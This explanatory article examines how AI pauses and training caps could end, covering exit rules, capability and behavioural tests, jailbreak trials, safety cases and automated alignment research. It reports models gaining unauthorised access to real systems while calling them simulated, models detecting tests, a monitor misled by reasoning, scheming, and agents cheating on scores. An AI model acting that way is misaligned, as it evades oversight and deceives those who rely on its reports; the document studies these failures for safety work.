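# How AI Pauses and Moratoria End: Exit Conditions and Their Problems

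## Why is an AI pause harder to end than to start?

An AI pause is a halt to a defined kind of AI work, most often training the most capable models, that its supporters intend to lift at some point. It is usually called a moratorium when an authority imposes it or a group of states or companies agrees to it. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. In the autumn of 2026, leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, proposed limits of their own. Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that how a pause would end has received little attention because early proposals concentrated on the restrictions themselves.

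### What a pause would stop

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers first pretrain it by running vast quantities of text and code through a very large program and repeatedly adjusting the program until it predicts well what comes next. Further training then brings out particular skills. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards pretraining as a simple but hard-to-interpret process that underlies most of modern AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pretraining is the slowest and most expensive stage. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a group of researchers estimated that a developer would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond the current frontier.

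Most proposals would not restrict inference, the separate activity of running a finished model to answer questions. In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) saw wide agreement that a moratorium would exempt systems already in use, academic research on them, and safety research that does not itself involve building dangerous systems.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of Anthropic, lists fairly standard fears: loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

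### A number to start, a judgement to finish

A pause can begin with a decision and something measurable. The signatories of the 2023 letter used a date and a comparison with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. A compute cap, which limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model, requires one number.

A pause is still politically hard to start. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June 2026 for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow down. In the same post, Anthropic conceded that whoever carried on while others paused could take the lead. Getting rivals to agree to start a pause may well be harder than getting them to agree to end it. But deciding to end one on safety grounds requires more knowledge. Worry about future models is reason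 enough to start a pause, while ending it requires judging how models that nobody has trained yet will behave, and the pause itself forbids training them to find out.

OpenAI's figures, which Pachocki published in November 2026, suggest that extrapolating from smaller models works for some things and badly for others. The company tracks log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text or code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason productively in written steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, and according to Free Press Journal he said that OpenAI does not know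 what they will be and may not be testing for them. Pachocki is unusually well placed to judge, but these are one company's measurements on its own code, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that no comparable figures from other developers are available.

Pachocki's remedy is lopsided in the same way. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone", as quoted in do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). He specified neither the first limit nor the milestone. The limit lacks only a number, on a scale by which OpenAI already measures its own models, but the milestone has no agreed scale yet. There is only a suggestion of what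 might count, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

One contributor to the forum discussion *Is pausing AI possible* argued that anyone arguing for a pause should also state the "resume" conditions. This demand is reasonable, but it is hard to meet if, as the same contributor suspected, the parties share no definition of aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that follows what developers and users intend.

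### The five parts of a pause

Every pause has a trigger, a scope, an exit condition, a decider and a default, whether or not its drafters thought about each of them. The table shows these parts in a small, recent case, Anthropic's delay of its next model, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describe it.

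| Part | What it settles | Anthropic's delay, announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that starts the pause | No incident; the company raised its own standard for safety and alignment |
| Scope | Which activity stops | Pretraining of the next flagship model; smaller internal research goes on |
| Exit condition | What must happen before the limit loosens or goes | January arrives and the company is satisfied with its progress in safety and security |
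| Decider | Who judges whether the exit condition holds | Anthropic |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides anything | By implication training starts, since an extension requires the company to find its progress wanting |

The scope of a pause determines what the people lifting it will have to judge. The essay *AI breakout time* lists several ways to set it: freeze every company at its current level, let laggards catch up with the leader but go no further, forbid progress past some dangerous capability, or limit the chips an organisation may hold or the compute that may go into one training run. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, but it is a rough proxy for capability because better data and methods keep improving models under a fixed cap, as Finke observes. By the third year of a compute cap, models that comply with it may therefore be much stronger than those its drafters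 had in mind, and whoever reviews the cap will have to assess that too.

The default, meaning what happens if officials do nothing, is the part of a pause that drafters most easily leave out. Two of the proposals Amodei made in November 2026 for American legislation show why it matters. The first would make a developer wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. The second would let the authorities block the training or deployment of a model that falls short of the safety standards for its level of capability. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes both. If the agency does nothing, the waiting period runs out, but a block on training has no end date, so it would presumably stay in place until the developer meets the standard.

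### Three designs

Pauses fall into three designs, depending on what ends them and what happens if nobody acts. A time-limited pause lapses on a set date if nobody acts. An indefinite pause has no end date and no stated finding that would end it, so it continues until the decision-maker lifts it. A conditional pause ordinarily continues until someone establishes a finding that the drafters specified in advance, such as a passed test or an agreement among experts.

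The 2023 letter proposed a time-limited pause, although the words "at least" left its end date open. The campaign group PauseAI instead asks, in *Mitigating pause failures*, for a pause until people can prove that they can build AI safely, which is a very demanding condition. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) would let developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds, and a 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban until there was scientific consensus and public support.

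Real proposals combine these designs. Manheim would make the moratorium on each type of dangerous model indefinite, but he expects safety experts inside the governing body to gradually build a consensus and relax the rules one domain at a time. A conditional pause also becomes indefinite in practice if nobody can produce the finding required to end it.

Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, for raising a compute cap by a step, from termination conditions, for ending the agreement permanently. He treats termination as a special case of relaxation, since a high enough cap amounts to no cap. If the cap were 10^26 operations per training run, a relaxation condition might allow 3 × 10^26, and testers could then study the new models before anyone discussed the next step. A termination condition would remove the cap altogether, so the people setting it would need confidence about models of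 any size.

Raising the cap in stages would also spread out the jump in progress that could follow a pause. Chips keep getting faster and cheaper during a pause, and Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, a review of that year's debate, describes the worry that developers could use all the accumulated hardware at once when it ends, making progress suddenly that would otherwise have come gradually. This store of unused progress is known as an overhang. Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses whom Alexander quotes at length, thought governments would struggle to raise the cap in stages. She predicted that as countries outside the pause caught up, pressure would mount to lift it as soon as possible, making a gradual exit difficult just when it mattered.

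### Two ways to get it wrong

Whoever applies an exit rule can lift the pause too early, so that developers train models that turn out to be dangerous, or hold it too long, so that people go without benefits that were safe to have. The harm from holding it too long is less vivid but still substantial. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure only a few years later. Alexander puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but he guesses that without AI the chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century is above 50%. Alexander's figures are hunches, and he still favours short, well-chosen pauses. But they show that someone can take the danger of AI seriously and also consider a pause that never ends a disaster.

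A little arithmetic shows how the two mistakes trade off. Let *p* be the chance that models above the cap are dangerous, *D* the damage if they are and the cap has gone, and *B* the benefit that people lose by waiting another year if they are not. Lifting the cap has the lower expected cost when *p* × *D* is less than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as saying that *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *D*). If the damage would be 99 times the lost benefit, the cap should stay unless the chance of danger is under 1%. If the damage would be only four times as large, anything under 20% will do. (The sum leaves out what researchers might learn during the extra year, which counts in favour of waiting if their work is moving and counts for little if it has stalled.)

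Hardly any exit rule contains such a percentage, but a burden of proof has the same effect. If developers must show that larger models are safe, the cap is lifted only when *p* is around 1% or lower. If regulators must show that larger models are dangerous, the cap is lifted unless *p* is large. With strong evidence, the choice between these rules hardly matters, because *p* ends up close to zero or one. Weak evidence leaves *p* somewhere in the middle, where the burden of proof determines the outcome. If the drafters assigned no burden, the outcome depends on whether the pause lapses or continues by default. Lapsing by default makes an early exit the more likely mistake, while continuing by default makes an overlong pause more likely.

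Regulators can also make a pause harder to end. Alexander argues that they fail in a predictable direction, stopping good things along with bad ones. His best example is American drug approval, which he says keeps medicines safe and fairly effective but has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through delay. His nuclear example is weaker. He says the United States has had no major nuclear accident since it set up its present regulator in 1975, but this overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Belrose instead expected political pressure, with the decision to lift a pause becoming a culture war "almost totally divorced from the actual state of safety research". That pressure could favor either keeping the pause or lifting it. Manheim argues that inaction, including leaving the default in place, is as much a choice as the most extreme response and must be justified like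 any other.

### One cap, three exit rules

Suppose a group of states caps every training run at 10^26 operations from the start of year one. In the middle of year two, a joint expert panel reports that its testers found no attempt at sabotage by any model trained at the cap. In many trials, however, the models detected that they were being tested, so their good behaviour is hard to interpret. The panel cannot say how a model trained with ten times the compute would behave. Its members put the chance that such a model would be dangerous at 5% to 30%, with 15% as a middle guess.

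Suppose the states had agreed that the cap would expire at the end of year two unless they voted to renew it. Those who want an extension now have to win a vote, and the report contains no alarming result to support their case. If the states split, the cap lapses, and developers who already have chips can immediately start training larger models, even though nobody has found that those models are safe.

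If the states had instead written an indefinite cap, the same split would keep it at 10^26. The governments that want to resume would need the votes, and the report contains no reassuring result for them to cite either. No date would require anyone to reconsider the cap, whether in year three or year ten.

Under a conditional rule, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers have not shown that models at 10^27 are safe, and the panel has not shown that they are dangerous, so the cap stays if the burden is on the developers and rises if it is on the panel. Even with the burden on the developers, the states would have to say how strong the proof must be. The panel's middle guess is that the larger models are 85% likely to be safe, which easily meets a standard of "more likely than not" but falls far short of 99%.

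## What evidence would justify resuming, and why is it missing?

The panel in the example had to judge a model at 10^27 operations that nobody had trained. Testers could have lowered its 15% estimate by showing either that such a model would lack the ability to do serious harm, or that it would have the ability but would not use it, whether on its own initiative or at a malicious user's request. Developers already gather evidence on both points before they release a finished model, and Finke draws on their methods for several of his candidate exit conditions.

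### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and records how many it completes. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows only that it couldn't do the task with the instructions, tools and time the testers gave it. Another team might get the same model to succeed with better instructions, more attempts or some further training, so scores are lower bounds on capability. The gap between a model's score and its capability can be large. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one Anthropic model got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right when asked plainly, but only 49% and 32.3% when the same questions were disguised in two ways that attackers use to get past safety filters.

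Finding a dangerous ability is a good reason to keep a cap, but failing to find one supports resuming only for the model tested, and only if the testers thought to look for the ability and tried hard to bring it out. Pachocki has conceded that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that come next. As models improve, tests will no longer be able to show that dangerous abilities are absent, because the models will have them. The case for resuming will then have to rest on how the models behave.

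### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests of alignment put a model in a situation where it could lie, cheat or exceed its authority, and count how often it does. Some are fixed sets of questions. Others, such as those run with the open-source tool Petri, use conversations of several turns to try to draw out bad behaviour.

These tests lose much of their value if the model can recognise them. Suppose the panel starts from a 15% chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model always passes. If a dangerous model would pass only one time in ten, a pass cuts the chance of danger to about 1.7%. If a dangerous model would pass nine times in ten because it usually recognises the test, a pass only cuts the chance to nearly 14%. The testers see the same result in both cases, so they need separate evidence about how often the model can tell a test from real use. What the model writes may not be enough,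 because a model does not always put everything it has noticed into words.

The opposite mistake also occurred in 2026, when a model took real systems for simulated ones. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and the company had never tried an exercise with such conflicting signs of whether the setting was real.

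Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. That is probably some progress. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was a simulation, which this time was true, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring real conduct from the 30% figure. A regulator deciding whether to lift a cap would face the same ambiguity.

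Reading a model's written reasoning helps, but less than one might hope. Anthropic first said the incidents happened because the models believed the systems were simulated, but later decided that what a model writes about itself was not enough evidence for so strong a claim. It also tested new automated monitors that read the reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the worst one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was being done. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better.

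### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to break a model's safeguards. It mostly addresses misuse. Testers usually look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of filters that screened one of the company's models' questions and answers for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave testers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

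Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. This time 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours. The filters held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal jailbreak. The public trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, though it could have patched them in normal service.

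Finke suggests that a relaxation condition could require a model above some level of capability that produces no harmful output in a test of this kind. The wording would matter a great deal. The two-month test would have met a rule that prohibited only universal jailbreaks, but the public trial would have broken that rule within a week. Neither would have met a rule that prohibited all harmful output, because testers got answers to some of the questions in both.

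The filters have improved since then. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of testing on a newer system without a universal jailbreak, while the system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In a footnote, they add that paid testers found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme then found some. Those experts needed substantial effort and automated tools, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could supply both. A clean test result therefore doesn't show that the filters would withstand attackers more capable than the testers.

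These filters also cover a narrow subject. Attackers have far more success when they try to make a model break the rules of a job it is doing, such as handling customer records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition in the spring of 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 leading models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. The paper also finds that more capable models were not consistently harder to break. GPT-4.5, which it describes as ten times larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly more robust. Developers have released many models since, but these results are a reason not to assume that the first model above a cap will be harder to break just because it is more capable.

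### What a clean run of tests can establish

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of occasions, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. To reach a bound of 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 470,000 if one trial fails.

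The same calculation applies to Anthropic's two jailbreak tests. If the 183 testers were a random sample of attackers, their failure to find a universal jailbreak ruled out only a success rate above about 1.6%, or one attacker in 61. In the public trial, one participant in 339 found one, a rate of about 0.3%. So the second result would not have contradicted the first even if the two systems had been identical.

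A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may still be too high. A service that handles ten million requests a day would fail up to a hundred times daily. Some trials are also slow. The runs in Anthropic's security incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. At 10 hours each, 300,000 runs would take three million hours, or 125 days with a thousand copies running in parallel. That would be expensive, but it would fit within a pause of a year or two.

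Making the trials resemble what comes later is harder. After finding the fourth incident in August, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of tests and training. It found the seven runs that made up the four incidents and nothing else as bad, a rate of about one run in 69 million. Its first search had covered only about 141,000 transcripts, those in which it thought a model could have reached the internet during a security exercise. Six of the seven runs were among them, or one in 23,500. In the simulated copy of the worst incident, the rate for the same model was about 80%. These rates differ because they describe different mixtures of situations, and a bound from one mixture is no guide to another. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but attackers look for the weakest point and share what they find.

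Ordinary use provides far more trials than any laboratory, but Finke finds the record of real accidents a weak basis for an exit condition. A clean record under a cap covers only models below the cap, and someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose. One public repository he cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them as caused by malicious actors.

### Reading the model, and proving things about it

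Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour. They hope to list the separate concepts, or features, that contribute to a model's output and to say when each one arises. With a complete list, they could look for deception directly, which would help considerably with the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested. Finke sketches an exit condition along these lines, requiring a capable model whose outputs can be explained by a complete set of understandable features, but adds that nobody has agreed on a precise version.

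Current tools are far from that. When Anthropic examined the activity inside Mythos 5, it found only weak signs that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Tools already work for more modest uses. The newer filters that Cunningham and colleagues describe include probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer. In their analysis, probes performed about as well as small separate filters and required almost no extra computation. But a probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect, so it can't show that nothing else is wrong, as an exit condition would require.

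A formal proof would be stronger evidence because it would cover every input, with no need to count trials. Finke takes a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as representative. Researchers would use interpretability to extract the algorithms a network has learned, write the safety requirements in a form that a computer can check, and then prove that the algorithms meet them. The first step depends on interpretability succeeding. According to Finke, many developers treat the whole programme as intractable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose neural networks, because people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for much simpler software.

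Writing proofs is becoming easier. Anthropic announced that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But Fermat's theorem can be stated in one line, and nobody has written down a comparable statement for "this model will not help to cause a catastrophe". A proof of the wrong statement would be worse than no proof if it persuaded people to lift the cap.

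### Safety cases

Since none of this evidence is enough alone, developers and regulators have taken up the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and other industries followed, including carmaking and healthcare. The argument divides a top claim into smaller ones until each rests on some piece of evidence, so a critic can check each claim and find the weakest. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, give an example whose top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophe. Below it they put two hazards, deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard they ask what controls apply during development,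 at release and afterwards.

Feakins and colleagues argue that the safety cases AI researchers have proposed so far do not meet the standard of the industries they borrow from. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when they start the design, and revise it until the system is retired. Most of the AI proposals start the case after the model is finished and rely on tests that found nothing wrong to show that it is safe to release. An aircraft engine, they note, is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and the tests are only one part of the safety case. AI developers also lack agreed industry standards like those carmakers can follow. Without these practices and standards, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision someone has already made.

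This criticism is fair, though it applies to published frameworks and sketches, and a company's full internal case could be better. The comparison with aircraft is also slightly unfair to AI developers, because aircraft designers can use well-understood physics and decades of accident records to connect a design choice to a lower risk of a crash. AI developers have much less theory and data to work with, and the York researchers accept that many quantitative methods from older industries may not transfer to AI.

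The older standard is also hard to apply when the possible harm is human extinction. British regulation asks operators to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of extinction appears to be infinite. In the earlier sum, *D* then has no upper limit, and no finite amount of testing makes *p* small enough. Someone has to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported cutting the risk of scheming, the covert pursuit of aims a model's developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. In an ordinary safety case, a named person would have to take responsibility for the remaining risk.

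Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that writing safety cases makes developers reason worse, and that they would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Their version would suit a pause better than the one they criticise. If the case has to begin before training does, a developer could submit it for a model that does not exist yet. It would cover the data, the training methods, the monitoring and the findings that would make the developer stop. A regulator could examine this while the cap was still in place, but the evidence that the methods work at the next scale would still have to come from smaller models.

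### Does a pause withhold its own exit evidence?

Some critics argue that a pause until AI is proven safe would become permanent, because it would prevent researchers from producing the evidence needed to end it. Safety researchers learn by trying an idea on a model, seeing where it goes wrong and correcting it. The failures that matter most may appear only in models more capable than today's, which a pause forbids anyone to build.

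A central part of Nora Belrose's 2023 case against a pause was that safety researchers learn by working with models. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when they had nothing like a general-purpose model to experiment on and, in her view, produced mostly theory that did little good. She thought researchers could already align GPT-4 pretty well and would learn little if confined to it. She also thought that alignment and capability research were almost inseparable, and that stopping one would therefore stall the other.

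The history is suggestive but a weak guide to a pause that begins now, because researchers under a cap would keep today's capable models, and researchers before 2020 had none. Today's models are far from fully understood. Even with access to the training data, Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning its model showed in the worst incident. The usual reply to the circularity argument is that existing models would keep researchers busy for a long time. That reply has merit, but studying existing models would not necessarily bring researchers closer to an answer about larger ones.

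In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether frontier models, which already help to develop their successors, could help alignment researchers as much. An experiment published in August gives a partial answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to repair ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

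The agents made progress on all ten failures, and the top method for each also improved the result on the hidden test. The chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for experienced human researchers. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans had up to eight hours and one attempt each, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

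Much of this supports the reply to Belrose. The models being repaired had roughly two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and no serious proposal for a pause would forbid work on models that small. The results also carried over to larger models, but Chen and colleagues could check this only because those models already existed. Under a cap, researchers could repeat the exercise on models up to the cap, but they would have to guess whether the results held for larger ones.

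Belrose's side can point out that the researcher in this experiment was a frontier model. A 2023 pause that froze training at GPT-4's level would have prevented Opus 4.8 and probably the experiment too. So the better tool for alignment research did come from capability research, as she would have predicted. But a pause that began in late 2026 would leave Opus 4.8 available. The circularity argument therefore weakens the later a pause starts, at least while newer models are better research assistants than older ones, but a later pause also starts closer to the danger.

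A second, smaller experiment came closer to the case that matters, in which an existing model helps align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version, which had full alignment training. Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, 158 against 156 on a general index, so the experiment tested only a small increase in capability. The researchers also warn that they did not test whether the repairs in their experiments would survive long further training on other tasks.

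The most serious limit, given in the paper's title, is that the agents could work only on well-characterised failures, because they need a benchmark to improve against. A failure that is new, or too rare to have been worth measuring in weaker models, has no benchmark. The experiments also did not cover alignment work in which people cannot reliably judge whether an answer is right. The agents needed watching too, as the researchers caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

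### What researchers could still do under a cap

A cap would leave existing and smaller models open to study. The table sets out what that allows for the research described so far.

| Research | What it needs | Under a cap on training |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the causes of known misbehaviour | Existing models, with their transcripts and training records | Possible, mainly for the developers who hold the records |
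| Repairing failures that have a benchmark | Small models and a capable AI assistant | Possible |
| Checking a repair on a larger model | The larger model | Possible up to the cap |
| Designing tests that models do not recognise | Existing models | Possible, but unproven on stronger models |
| Predicting the failures of the next generation | Several past generations to learn from | Possible for past generations, with no new one to check against |
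| Finding failures that first appear above the cap | A model above the cap | Impossible |

Time would help with most of these. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to show up only when a model works on its own for days, so researchers will need many long runs to see them reliably. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to get feedback on. A pause would let alignment work catch up. It would also suit their proposal to train a forecaster on the records of earlier models, using what developers knew about one generation to predict what went wrong in the next.

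Waiting will not produce the evidence in the last row. To get it, the states would have to let someone train a model above the cap, ideally just one, a little larger than its predecessors and isolated from the outside world while testers study it. This is the case for raising a cap in small steps, and it answers part of the circularity argument, since each step produces evidence for the next. But the first step has to rely on evidence from below the cap, and keeping the model out of public use does not make that step safe. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during testing, in exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet.

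## What happens when a time-limited pause runs out?

A time-limited pause can end without any of the evidence described so far. It ends on a set date whether or not researchers have learned anything, so the parties can agree to it without settling what "safe" means. But they leave open what happens after that date, when every developer may again train the largest model it can afford.

### What the 2023 letter asked for

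*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter published by the Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 "for at least 6 months". The Institute is a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, and its letter has since collected almost 32,000 signatures. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. They did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) noted that month.

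The letter also calls for laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers introduce dedicated AI regulators, tracking for large stocks of computing power, certification, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

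Nothing in the letter makes the end of the pause depend on this work. Elsewhere, though, the signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that this confidence "must be well justified". Taken alone, that passage describes a conditional pause with no end date. If the laboratories had stopped in March and only half finished the protocols by late September, they could have resumed under the six-month term but would have had to wait under the passage about confidence. The words "at least" fit either reading, and the letter names nobody to decide which one applies.

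The standard of proof is also unclear. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal trials and suggests near-certainty. But a footnote to the phrase cites a principle from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A regulator could accept a good deal of risk under that wording.

Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute, which had drafted it, published *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute mainly wanted the competing companies to use the six months to coordinate, and it conceded that the governance measures listed in the letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

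The organisers of the 2023 debate that Alexander reviewed in *Pause For Thought* could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter calling for one. Alexander thinks the six-month pause was a compromise that nobody really supported, and that people signed the letter to show support for one or another of the positions behind it.

### After six months and after a year

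No laboratory began the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter called for, so there was no pause to run out. The Institute counted the six months from the letter's publication and marked their end with *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). It now asked for permanent rules, including registration of large stocks of computing power, audits, and licences that developers would get only by proving their systems safe, secure and ethical. The licensing requirement would put the burden of proof on developers and would have no end date.

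The signatories' comments suggest that many of them had not cared much about the exact length of the pause. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wrote that he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, complained that there had been plenty of talk but no new laws after six months.

A year later, the Institute's director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. He also noted that President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries had signed a declaration at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. Some of the preparatory work the letter called for had therefore begun without a pause, though Aguirre thought the technology had advanced faster than the rules. He asked lawmakers to impose safety from outside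 the companies and did not propose a new time limit. The Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting a ban but no time limit.

The six-month pause never started, so it provides little evidence about how pauses expire. But the Institute's reasons for wanting one were at least as strong in September 2023, when it would have ended, as they were in March. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explicitly rejects the six-month term in favour of a pause of indeterminate length.

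### "An extra year or two"

The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Amodei did not sign the 2023 letter. When he asked for a slowdown in September 2026, he said a pause had made little sense to him in 2023 because he could not see what researchers would do with the time. In his view, models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. If a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

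Amodei's year or two, unlike the letter's six months, measures how much later dangerous capabilities should arrive, and he says explicitly that training would continue. Each model's delay would end once its developer had taken adequate time to align and safeguard it and outside evaluators had confirmed this. For the slowdown as a whole, his phrase implies only that the extra time runs out when critically capable models arrive, whether or not anyone has used it well. Nobody could tell how much time was left without a definition of "critical".

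In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, which would end automatically. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the resulting delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the group's model, a waiting period that applied to every improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

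These medians are well short of a year, though the distributions are very wide and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland also disputes that a year or two would be enough. He expects researchers to need many years to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and he doubts that the United States could slow down for that long without an agreement with China.

### What developers do while they wait

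A developer that knows when a pause will end can plan for it. A pause on training leaves it free to gather data, order chips and test ideas on small models, so that its next large run can start on the first permitted day. Alexander reports a common view in 2023 that companies needed more than six months of such work before their next big model. If so, a six-month pause would have delayed them very little. A company that had planned to start training in month four would have been delayed by two months.

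A pause can cause a delay much shorter than the pause itself. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Slower companies also use the time to catch up. PauseAI accepts that a time-based pause could let a larger group of less careful developers reach the frontier by the end date, and gives this as a reason to require proof of safety instead. The Institute's staff answered in their FAQ that six months is too little time for others to catch up.

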